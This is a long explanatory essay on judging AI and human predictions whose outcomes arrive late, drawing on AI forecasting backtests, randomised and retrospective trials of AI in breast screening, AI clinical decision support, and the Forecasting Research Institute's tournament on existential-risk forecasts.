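*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting developer Vaticinus, used a test of this kind on 25 ForecastBench rounds. It reports that leading general-purpose models added almost no information to the market price, while the superforecasters added far more in their one round. The preprint came out a month before the parity announcement, and its conclusion is about general-purpose models, whereas Cassi's system is built for forecasting.

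Good Judgment cites a Financial Times backtest on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did only as well as the market. Copying the market would produce the same result, and one of the system's explanations included the phrase "relied heavily on market-based trackers".

Superforecasters can sometimes beat a live market price. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the two on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better. Alaska was still counting votes, so its race was scored as a Democratic win. About three quarters of the lead came from Iowa, Ohio and Michigan. The superforecasters were more confident than Polymarket of a Democratic win in all three, so a single national swing toward Republicans could have turned the lead into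 a loss.

### From a backtest to a live test

Alur and colleagues tested the AIA Forecaster, which belongs to the hedge fund Bridgewater. Several AI agents research each question separately, and a supervisor agent then investigates their disagreements. A final step moves the combined forecast away from 50%, because language models' forecasts tend to be too close to it.

Alur and colleagues ran the AI on the ForecastBench questions that the superforecasters had answered in July 2024. The AI scored 0.1076 and the superforecasters scored 0.1110, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Because both answered the same questions, the comparison needed no adjustment for difficulty. But many of the outcomes were already known when the AI ran, and it could have found them while searching.

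The researchers estimated that 1.65% of search results leaked later information. Removing every forecast that an automatic checker had flagged raised the Brier score of a simpler version of the system only from 0.1159 to 0.1161. But the checker had missed 9 of 25 real leaks in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. A small amount of leakage would have been enough to produce the AI's lead. Under the earlier formula for leaked information, moving every forecast 1.5% of the way towards the true outcome would turn a score of 0.1110 into 0.1076.

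The Metaculus review *AI Forecasting in 2026* did not accept this backtest or similar ones as conclusive and called for live tests. Paleka and colleagues also consider live tests ideal.

Alur and colleagues ran a small live test. Each night from 15 to 21 August 2025, they gave the system 250 questions from prediction markets that were still open and blocked its access to prices. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. The system had a Brier score of 0.1002 on these and the market price had 0.1111, but the sample was too small to show which was more accurate.

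The live test removed the risk of leakage, but it compared the AI with market prices instead of superforecasters, so it could not confirm the claim about superforecasters. The 64 markets were also unusual because they closed so quickly. A market on whether something will happen by December usually closes in August only if the event has happened, so early results can contain too many Yes answers.

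A larger sample could have settled the comparison with the market. The test would have needed about 280 closed markets for an 80% chance of detecting a lead of this size, if the gap between the AI's score and the market's varied across questions as much as the superforecasters' gap did in 2024. The real number is probably higher, because the superforecasters had seen the market prices and the AI had not, so the AI's forecasts would tend to differ more from those prices.

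## A randomised trial of AI in breast screening

In the live test of Bridgewater's system, too few markets had closed to show whether the AI or the market was more accurate. Medical researchers try to avoid this problem by calculating before a trial how many cases they need, and they also commit publicly to how they will judge the result. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, its researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden to screening with or without AI.

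In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. They can send a difficult case to arbitration, where two radiologists look again and decide together whether to recall the woman for further tests. Half the women in MASAI had this standard double reading.

For the other half, a commercial AI system called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, about 7% of the total. The radiologists saw the score as they read (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). On the higher-scoring mammograms, they then turned on marks showing where the AI had found something suspicious.

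MASAI compared radiologists using AI with pairs of radiologists working without it. Every mammogram was read by at least one radiologist, who could overrule the AI, so the results do not show whether AI reads mammograms better than radiologists do.

### What the researchers fixed in advance

The trial's entry in a public registry, which Syfrah (2021) reproduces, went online three days before the first woman enrolled. It listed the main outcome as the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a negative screening and before the next one is due. The number of cancers found at screening would have given a quicker answer, but a programme can raise that number by finding small tumours that would never have made anyone ill. Interval cancers, by contrast, tend to be aggressive.

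The researchers set out to show non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. They set the margin at 20% and calculated that they would need 100,000 women. Non-inferiority is a sensible aim when the new method has another advantage, which here was a large saving in radiologists' work.

The plan also specified how to count women whose screening did not go as intended. Software failures left 342 mammograms in the AI group without a score, so radiologists read them in the standard way. The analysis still counts those women in the AI group. A clinic that adopts the AI will have such failures too, and excluding the women could make the two groups less alike.

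The protocol planned three analyses, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes. The first covered 80,033 women and found more cancers with AI, though the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.052). Early analyses are risky if researchers can stop as soon as they like the result, as in the earlier coin-toss example. In MASAI, enrolment continued to the planned size, and the lead researcher, Kristina Lång, was the only participating radiologist who learned the early results before enrolment ended.

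The researchers could not hide the groups from the radiologists, who could see whether a mammogram had a score. Some radiologists may have read more carefully because they knew they were testing the AI. The women did not know their group, and cancer diagnoses were based on pathology reports, which reduced the risk of bias.

### Why they assigned women at random

Two forecasters can usually answer the same question and wait for the same outcome because their forecasts don't affect it, but reading a mammogram can lead to treatment that changes the outcome. If a radiologist spots a tumour and a surgeon removes it, nobody will ever know whether it would have caused symptoms before the next screening. To compare interval cancers under two methods, researchers need two groups of women who are alike except in how radiologists read their mammograms. Random assignment makes large groups alike on average,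 even in ways nobody has measured.

Without randomisation, the groups being compared can differ, as they did in a German study. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women whose radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use AI. The AI rated 59.4% of the mammograms as normal in the group read with its help and 53.3% in the other group.

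In the raw figures, radiologists using AI recalled 16% more women and found 8% more cancers per woman screened. After Eisemann and colleagues adjusted for the AI's rating and for which radiologists had read the mammogram, the AI group had 2.5% fewer recalls and 17.6% more cancers found. They checked the adjustment by applying it to a comparison that should have shown no effect, and the difference was only 0.8%. The adjusted figures may well be right, but they depend on a statistical model, whereas anyone can calculate MASAI's result by dividing one count by the other.

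The results of a randomised trial also reflect how the AI affects the people who use it. Hernström and colleagues wanted the risk scores to make radiologists more alert to high-risk mammograms and less likely to recall women with low-risk ones. Scoring the AI and the radiologists separately on the same images would miss this effect.

### What "12% fewer" means

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the full results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (The Lancet, January 2026), more than three years after the last woman enrolled. The table also includes detection and workload figures from the 2025 report, with 95% intervals in brackets.

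| | Radiologists with AI | Two radiologists | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) | ratio 0.88 (0.65–1.18) |
| Cancers found at screening per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) | ratio 1.29 (1.09–1.51) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) | p = 0.031 |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | p = 0.88 |
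| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 | 44.2% fewer (no interval published) |

The interval cancer rates come from small counts. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives them as 82 among the 53,043 women in the AI group and 93 among the 52,872 in the other. The interval for the ratio follows almost entirely from those two counts. Its ends are 0.88 divided and multiplied by

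exp(1.96 × √(1/82 + 1/93)) = 1.35,

which gives 0.65 and 1.18. The results are therefore compatible with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise. The whole interval lies below 1.20, so AI-supported screening met the 20% margin. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time.

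The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* puts the same result at 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more. For a group the size of MASAI's, that is 11 fewer interval cancers, with a range from 37 fewer to 15 more.

The AI group narrowly met the margin. With 84 interval cancers instead of 82, the upper end of the confidence interval would have been 1.21, and the trial would have missed its main goal. With so few cancers, a trial comparing two equally good methods would meet the margin only about a quarter of the time.

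Many reports nevertheless presented the 12% as an established benefit. Allegretto wrote in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI-supported screening reduces interval cancers by 12%. The headline is wrong, since interval cancers are those that screening did not find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), a breast radiologist called the 12% reduction a clinically relevant improvement, but a panel of experts noted in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* that the reduction was not significant.

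"12% fewer" correctly describes the women in the trial and is the best single estimate of the AI's effect. A reduction is more likely than an increase, but the next 100,000 women could plausibly show no reduction.

Lund University also announced 27% fewer interval cancers of aggressive subtypes. That figure comes from 43 cancers against 59, a gap that would arise by chance about 11% of the time, even before correcting for the other subgroups the researchers compared. Gommers and colleagues present the subgroup counts only descriptively.

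### More cancers found at screening

The evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers is much stronger. They found 338 with AI and 262 without, and the confidence interval for the ratio is entirely above 1. The extra detections account for most of the rise in sensitivity, which is the share of all cancers that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI, or 338/(338 + 82), and 73.8% without. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%.

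Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom the radiologists did not recall. It was the same in both groups, with 772 false alarms in the AI group and 765 in the other. The radiologists therefore did not find the extra cancers by recalling a larger share of healthy women.

Radiologists using AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the other 65 may be tumours that would have surfaced later, which would make finding them early valuable. Others may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues point out that 53 of the 76 were invasive and that the AI group had no more of the lowest-grade non-invasive tumours. However, the largest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive, with 100 in the AI group and 67 in the control group.

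Sánchez notes that none of the three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Lång told Allegretto that the team will study the next round of screening. If AI mostly finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer advanced ones should appear in the AI group from that round on.

The fall in workload needs no such follow-up. Hernström and colleagues give no confidence interval for the 44.2%, but chance is unlikely to have moved it by more than half a percentage point, because it depends mainly on the share of mammograms that score 10. The AI mostly removes second readings of low-risk mammograms, which tend to be quick, so it may save a smaller share of hours than of readings. In the German study, which used a different AI system, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms that the AI had rated normal and 67 seconds on the rest.

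### The same mammograms read by AI and radiologists

Another Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, did compare AI directly with radiologists (Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence for breast cancer detection in screening mammography in Sweden*). Two radiologists and an AI system read the mammograms of the same 55,581 women at a Stockholm hospital, without seeing each other's readings. If any of them flagged a mammogram, it went to arbitration by two radiologists, who could see the AI's findings. The researchers could then work out which cancers each combination of readers would have found.

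| First readers | Cancers found | Ratio to two radiologists (95% interval) | Women recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists | 250 | – | 1,629 |
| One radiologist and AI | 261 | 1.04 (1.00–1.09) | 1,556 |
| AI alone | 246 | 0.98 (0.93–1.04) | 861 |
| Two radiologists and AI | 269 | 1.08 (1.04–1.11) | 1,716 |

Dembrower and colleagues had set a margin of 15%, because earlier research had found that the least sensitive quarter of radiologists detected about 15% fewer cancers than the most sensitive quarter. All three combinations with AI met it easily. "AI alone" still relied on radiologists for arbitration, so the result does not show that a clinic could operate without radiologists.

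The paired table from earlier can be used to compare the AI with two radiologists. Both flagged 227 of the cancers, the AI alone flagged another 19, and the radiologists alone flagged another 23. If the two were equally good at detecting cancer, a split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 64% of the time.

Pairing also makes the estimates much more precise. MASAI had almost twice as many women, but its interval for cancers found at screening is 0.42 wide, compared with 0.09 for one radiologist and AI.

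However, ScreenTrustCAD cannot compare interval cancers. When the AI missed a tumour and a radiologist caught it, the woman was treated, so nobody can tell whether the tumour would have become apparent before her next screening. Only women with a flagged mammogram could have further tests, so the study also left out cancers that all three readers missed. Lång's team plans to run its AI on the mammograms of MASAI's other group, which would allow both kinds of comparison in one trial.

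### AI advice in general medicine

Researchers have also begun to test AI against patients' outcomes outside imaging. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a trial in which 103 Kenyan clinicians treated 9,691 patients in 2025. For a random half of the clinicians, a language model checked their notes and warned of possible mistakes. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* identifies the model as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinicians rather than patients because a clinician who had learned from the AI's advice could not forget it when treating the next patient.

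Treatment failed within 14 days for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the other group (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw failure rate was higher with AI and the adjusted odds were lower, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and only 401 to the other.

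The AI looked better when experts judged its advice. They reviewed 1,000 of its most serious warnings and rated 92% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases, and the experts considered 72% of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it unjustified. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Arora and Singhal, 2025), an earlier study of the same tool, reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors with AI, again as judged by physicians. Better decisions may have made little measurable difference because about 98% of patients in each group had no treatment failure.

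*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AMIE system in Boston. AMIE questioned patients before a clinic visit and recorded a list of possible diagnoses. Eight weeks later, three doctors who had not seen the list used each patient's records to decide the final diagnosis. AMIE's list included that diagnosis, or something very close, for 88 of 98 patients, and put it first for 55. Blinded reviewers found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists and those of the treating doctors, but rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and better value.

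The reference standard, the procedure for deciding the correct diagnosis, was weaker here than in the breast studies. No test had confirmed the final diagnosis for 52 of the 98 patients, and it usually rested on the treating doctor's opinion. The clinic had sent those doctors AMIE's list before the visit, so some of the agreement may have come from doctors adopting its suggestions.

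## Cancers the AI flagged and the radiologists dismissed

When an AI flags a mammogram and the radiologists dismiss it, the woman gets no further tests, so only a later cancer diagnosis can show that the AI was right. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) studied such disagreements in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, using stored mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres. Most of the images dated from 2016, so the researchers could look up which women had been diagnosed with cancer within 39 months.

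The images were old, but the 22 readers who judged them did not know the outcomes. The researchers left out women whose mammograms had been used to train the AI or set its threshold, so the AI could not have already learned the answers. This makes the study a fairly clean backtest. Google made the AI, and several of the researchers work there.

### What arbitration removed

The researchers compared two versions of the screening process. One used the recorded opinions of each mammogram's two original readers. The other replaced the second reader with the AI. Pairs of the 22 readers then arbitrated 8,732 cases afresh. They could see the original readers' notes, any earlier mammograms and, in the AI version, boxes the AI had drawn around suspicious areas.

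The table shows the share of women whom at least one first-stage reader flagged, and the share whom the arbitration process finally recalled.

| | Women | Two readers: flagged | Two readers: recalled | One reader and AI: flagged | One reader and AI: recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer found at that screening | 352 | 100% | 92.6% | 99.1% | 92.3% |
| Interval cancer | 136 | 15.4% | 5.9% | 32.4% | 8.8% |
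| Cancer found at the next screening | 235 | 12.8% | 5.5% | 34.0% | 8.1% |
| All cancers | 723 | 55.7% | 48.0% | 65.4% | 49.2% |
| No cancer | 44,879 | 8.7% | 3.5% | 11.8% | 3.2% |

With the AI as second reader, the share of interval cancers flagged before arbitration rose from 15.4% (21 women) to 32.4% (44 women). Arbitration reduced this to 8.8% (12 women), compared with 8 women when both readers were human. The pattern was similar for cancers found at the next screening, three years later. Warren and colleagues conclude that using the AI this way would not have led to earlier detection. This approach met their non-inferiority margin of 5 percentage points, and they estimate that it would have saved about 40% of the reading time.

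Each of the first three rows of the table is unfair on its own. The original screening could only find a cancer if at least one of the two original readers had flagged it, so the human pair automatically scores 100% in the first row. The next two rows contain only cancers that the original screening did not find, which puts the same pair at a disadvantage. The row for all cancers is a much fairer comparison. In that row, the AI version scored almost 10 points higher before arbitration, but with more false alarms. After arbitration it scored 1.2 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

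The arbitrators overruled the AI in 93 cases where it had recalled a woman with cancer. Of these cancers, 28 were interval cancers and 52 were found at the next screening. Radiologists had caught the other 13 at the original screening, but the new arbitrators dismissed them.

The arbitrators also overruled the AI on 2,307 of the 3,124 healthy women it had recalled, sparing about 25 healthy women further tests for every cancer they wrongly dismissed. They were fairly good at telling women with cancer from healthy women, since 3.9% of the AI recalls they rejected involved cancer, compared with 20% of the women they finally recalled in the AI version. Accepting every AI recall would have raised the share of women called back from 3.9% to about 9%.

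### Why the readers said no

Earlier mammograms seem to have influenced many of these decisions. The readers had an earlier image for three quarters of the 93 overruled cancers, but for only half of all the arbitrated cases in the AI version. Warren and colleagues suggest that the readers may have seen no change since the last screening and concluded that the AI was wrong. The readers knew that the AI does not use earlier images.

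Checking an earlier mammogram for change is usually a sensible way to dismiss an AI's false alarms. In Norway, Martiniussen, Bergan and colleagues (2026), in *High risk score of breast cancer by artificial intelligence*, reviewed 120 mammograms that two AI systems had both placed in their riskiest 5%, although the women stayed free of cancer for up to six years. About 70% of the AI marks were on calcifications alone, small deposits of calcium that are often harmless. The reviewers rated 56 of 60 cases as normal when they had an earlier mammogram, and 35 of 60 when they did not. They knew that none of the women had cancer, so they probably found it easier to dismiss the marks than a working radiologist would. Comparing mammograms will also fail when a tumour is growing too slowly for the change to show.

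The British readers also had little information for judging the AI's marks. They saw its boxes but no score for how suspicious each one was. In the overruled cancer cases, the AI drew an average of 1.27 boxes in the wrong place, about ten times as many as in a typical healthy woman's mammograms. Only one of the 22 readers had used AI before. In a survey afterwards, 15 of 21 respondents said they "somewhat trusted" it, the second-lowest of five options.

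### Marks in the wrong place

Independent experts had recorded the location of the cancer in 84 of the 93 overruled cases. In 44 of these the AI had marked it correctly, though in 20 it had marked other places too. Another four women had more than one cancer, and the AI had marked one and missed another. In the remaining 36 cases, the AI had not marked the cancer.

In those 36 cases, the AI was right if it was predicting that the woman would receive a cancer diagnosis within 39 months, but wrong if it was predicting a cancer inside the box, and the arbitrators had good reason to reject that prediction. The prediction about the box matters more to a clinic, because doctors who investigate the wrong spot may find nothing and reassure the woman. The resolution rule for an AI's recall should therefore specify the location as well as the diagnosis.

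Some of the AI's correct recalls must also be luck. It marked something on 7% of the women who stayed healthy. If its marks had been unrelated to future cancers, it would still have marked about 26 of the 371 women who had an interval cancer or one found at the next screening. It marked about 105 of them, but roughly half of the marks were in the wrong place. These misplaced marks alone outnumber the 26 expected by chance, so the AI may partly have been responding to signs of a higher general risk, such as dense breast tissue, without detecting the tumour.

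A Swiss study gives another reason to allow for luck. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) showed three radiologists the last screening mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers, mixed with 90 normal ones. The radiologists found something worth investigating in 37 of the 119. A different AI system gave a score of at least 50 out of 100 to 51% of those 37 and to 13.4% of the other 82. Since 13.4% of women without cancer also score that high, the AI did no better than chance at that threshold on the cancers that the radiologists could not see even on a second look. Subelack and colleagues nevertheless take the high scores among those 82 as a sign that AI can pick up risks that radiologists cannot see.

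### How the length of follow-up decides the winner

Warren and colleagues could count the cancers that radiologists had dismissed only because they had 39 months of records. With a shorter follow-up, most of those cancers would have counted as false alarms by the AI. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of follow-up length in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*. They used VAI.B, a collection of Swedish mammograms for testing AI, to compare three commercial systems with the radiologists who had originally read the images. They counted a mammogram as showing cancer if the woman was diagnosed within a fixed period, and they varied that period.

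The radiologists' sensitivity was 93% at 12 months of follow-up, 73% at 24 months, 54% at 36 months and 33% at 48 months. They beat all three AI systems at 12 and 24 months, and the AI systems matched them only at 36 months. The mammograms, the radiologists' decisions and the AI scores were the same throughout, so a researcher could have reported either a clear win for the radiologists or a tie by choosing the length of follow-up.

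Doctors find cancers early only when a radiologist flags them. The woman then has a biopsy within weeks, and the radiologist gets credit for a correct call. If only the AI flags a tumour, nobody does a biopsy, and the tumour goes unrecorded until it causes symptoms or a radiologist notices it at a later screening.

In this invented example, the experts and the AI are equally good, each flagging 60 of 100 tumours. A quarter of the tumours the experts miss cause symptoms within a year.

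| Who flagged the tumour | Tumours | Diagnosed within 12 months | Diagnosed eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Experts only | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| AI only | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| **Experts' sensitivity** | | 60/70 = 86% | 60/100 = 60% |
| **AI's sensitivity** | | 45/70 = 64% | 60/100 = 60% |

After a year, the experts appear to be 22 points better. The AI also appears to have raised 15 more false alarms than it actually did, because 15 of the tumours it correctly flagged have not yet been diagnosed.

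This bias can affect whole reviews of the evidence. A 2021 review by Freeman and colleagues concluded that 94% of the AI systems it covered were less accurate than radiologists. Schurz and colleagues think this result was probably due to a 12-month follow-up.

The screening interval is a better argument for a 36-month follow-up than the tie is. Swedish women are usually screened every two years, so a 24-month follow-up stops just as the next screening begins. It leaves out many of the tumours that radiologists missed and that caused no symptoms before that screening. The British study used 39 months for the same reason, because it followed women who were screened every three years. The tie at 36 months does not prove that the period is fair, because if the AI systems were worse than radiologists, a fair test would show them losing, and the period that produced a tie would be too long.

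A longer follow-up also includes tumours that did not exist on the day of the mammogram. The radiologists' 33% at 48 months therefore does not mean they overlooked two thirds of the visible cancers. Counting new tumours can also raise an AI's score for recognising women at high risk, even if it cannot see a tumour. Researchers should set the follow-up period before the test, make it long enough to include the next screening but not much longer, and report results for other periods as well.

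### Testing what only the AI flagged

Doctors can avoid waiting years to learn who was right by immediately testing the patients whom only the AI flagged. These disagreements show which side is better, and immediate testing gives the AI's flags the same chance of being confirmed as the radiologists' flags.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 15,356 women in Germany. Two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and the AI acted as a third reader. Mammograms went to arbitration if either radiologist found them suspicious or the AI gave them its highest score.

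The programme found 115 cancers. At least one of the two radiologists had flagged 105 of them. The AI had flagged 102, including the 10 that both radiologists had missed, but had missed 13 that the radiologists had caught. If the AI and the pair of radiologists were equally good at detecting cancer, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 10 would arise by chance about 68% of the time. An average single radiologist would have caught about 88 of the cancers.

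Finding the 10 extra cancers required discussing 861 more cases and recalling 149 more women. About one in 15 of these extra recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with nearly one in seven of the recalls from the radiologists' own flags.

The extra cancers may also have been less dangerous. Nine of the ten were invasive, but all nine were of a type that usually grows slowly, so some might never have caused harm. Four of the 13 cancers that the AI missed were triple-negative, a type that tends to be aggressive. These numbers are too small to show a general pattern, but a test that counts every cancer equally would not reveal one even if it existed. Lehnen and colleagues also did not follow the women for long enough to count interval cancers.

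Of the 861 cases that only the AI had flagged, the arbitrators dismissed 712 without further tests, so even this study may have left some cancers uncounted. Arbitrators can also be harder to convince when the flag comes from an AI. Radiology Business' *Not all radiologists are buying what AI is selling* reports that arbitrators in the ScreenTrustCAD study recalled 4.6% of the women whom only the AI had flagged and 14.2% of those whom only one radiologist had flagged. Yet 22% of the women recalled from the first group had cancer, compared with 3.4% from the second, so the AI's flags led to about twice as many cancer diagnoses per woman flagged. This suggests that the arbitrators should have recalled more of the women the AI flagged, although they may have picked out the obvious cancers and correctly dismissed the rest.

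An AI can also prompt the radiologist to look again before the decision is final. In the German study by Eisemann and colleagues, the AI showed such a warning on 2,233 mammograms, and radiologists accepted it on 1,077. They recalled 541 of the women whose warnings they had accepted, and 204 of those recalled had cancer. The AI wasn't responsible for all 204 detections, because a second radiologist read the same mammograms and would have caught some of the cancers anyway.

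### Using MRI as the judge

*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* (Salim, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a Stockholm trial called ScreenTrustMRI. The researchers ran an AI on the mammograms of 59,354 women and invited those whom the radiologists had cleared but whose AI scores were above a high threshold, which 6.9% of women exceeded. Of the 1,315 who agreed to take part, 663 were randomly assigned to have an MRI scan, which detects more cancers than a mammogram does, and 652 to have none, so the radiologists' view of the mammogram did not affect which participants had the scan.

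By the time of the report, 559 women had had the scan and 36 of them had cancer, a rate of 64 per 1,000. An earlier Dutch trial, DENSE, chose women for MRI because they had very dense breasts and found 16.5 cancers per 1,000 scans. The AI had therefore identified many women whose cancers the radiologists had missed, without anyone having to wait for the tumours to cause symptoms.

However, the AI had not necessarily detected those cancers in the images. Its score combined visible signs of cancer with the woman's general risk and with how easily her breast tissue could hide a tumour. For 16 of the 36 cancers, the score for risk or for hidden tumours was higher than the score for visible signs. The AI was right that these women needed another test, but this does not show that a radiologist should have recalled them based on the mammogram. Salim and colleagues plan to have radiologists reread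 the images to find out.

The trial also cannot show how many cancers the AI missed, because women with lower scores did not have MRI. Scanning a random sample of them would provide an estimate, but it would be expensive. Salim and colleagues estimate that among 8,101 women with clear mammograms, about 57 cancers would normally be found over the next screening cycle. If MRI found only those cancers, it would take about 140 scans to find each one.

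### When treatment erases the evidence

Testing the AI's flags at once brings back the problem that treatment can prevent the predicted outcome.

Suppose an AI correctly estimates that each of 1,000 women has a 6% chance of a cancer that will surface within about two years. If nobody acts, 60 cancers will surface. But if all the women have MRI and doctors find and treat 50 of those tumours, only 10 will surface. Someone who looked only at later diagnoses would conclude that the true risk was 1% and that the AI had overestimated it sixfold, and the apparent error would be larger still if doctors had found and treated more of the tumours.

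In the DENSE trial, inviting women to have MRI halved the number of interval cancers. Judging the selection of women by their later interval cancers would therefore have undercounted those at risk.

Counting the tumours found by MRI as correct predictions solves part of this problem, but it can give the AI too much credit. Some of those tumours would be overdiagnosed, meaning that they would never have caused harm and were found only because someone looked for them. Radiologists get the same undue credit whenever they recall a woman with a harmless tumour.

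A registered prediction can avoid both errors if it states what will happen when nobody acts on it, such as the chance that a cancer will surface within 27 months if the woman has no extra scan. Resolving the prediction then requires comparable women who do not have the scan, and random assignment provides them, as it did in MASAI. In ScreenTrustMRI, the 652 women assigned to no scan continued with ordinary screening, and their AI scores were as high as those of the women assigned to a scan.

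The trial's main outcome is the number of advanced cancers in each group 27 months after the first mammogram. These include interval cancers, invasive tumours larger than 15 millimetres and cancers that have spread to the lymph nodes. If early treatment helps, the MRI group should have fewer of them. If the group without MRI has about as many cancers in total as the MRI group by then, most of the tumours that MRI found would have surfaced anyway. If it has far fewer, many of those tumours would have surfaced later or not at all.

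The researchers planned to complete the follow-up in August 2025. On 13 April 2026, five years after the first women joined, they submitted the main results for publication, according to *Forskningsrapport* (Strand, 2026), a report to the Swedish charity that helped fund the trial.

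## Forecasts of AI catastrophe, where the outcome is decades away

Nobody will know for decades whether AI causes a global catastrophe, and it can happen only once, whereas breast-cancer researchers can see within a few years how a disagreement turned out. The main dispute about the AI risk is between groups of people rather than between people and AI. Many specialists in AI risk think a catastrophe this century is quite likely, while most superforecasters think it very unlikely. Since 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute has looked for earlier events that could show which group is closer to the truth, in the most developed attempt so far to find early tests for a distant, one-time event.

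### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and specialists in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The Institute rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, about the distance from the 50th to the 57th percentile, and could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of the educated public.

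Both the specialists and the superforecasters underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to the actual results on three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The last column is the likelihood ratio in the specialists' favour.

| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
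| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold-medal standard by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The four ratios multiplied together favour the specialists by about 65 to 1. But the four outcomes had much the same cause, which was that language models improved faster than people expected. If the four count as a single question, the ratio is only about 3 to 1.

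The specialists made larger errors on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50 and the specialists' $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the specialists 0.60 million. The specialists expected faster change than the superforecasters did in both fields, which helped their scores on AI but hurt them on climate. The overall tie therefore depends partly on the mix of questions.

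Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

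The Institute had hoped the early results would show whose long-term forecasts to trust, but they did not. The correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This result rules out a strong link between forecasting skill and views on risk, but not a modest one. Even if all 169 people answered enough questions to count, a correlation near zero would have an uncertainty of about 0.15 either way. Luck would also make a real correlation look smaller. If half the variation in people's scores on the 38 questions was luck, a true correlation of 0.2 would show up as only 0.14.

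### Twenty-two people look for an early test

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with an adversarial collaboration, which supplied several of the flawed signposts discussed earlier. It asked 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics for the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, roughly meaning human extinction or the collapse of civilisation. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two specialists. The worried participants were all specialists, and were recommended by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common. Their estimates therefore do not represent AI specialists in general.

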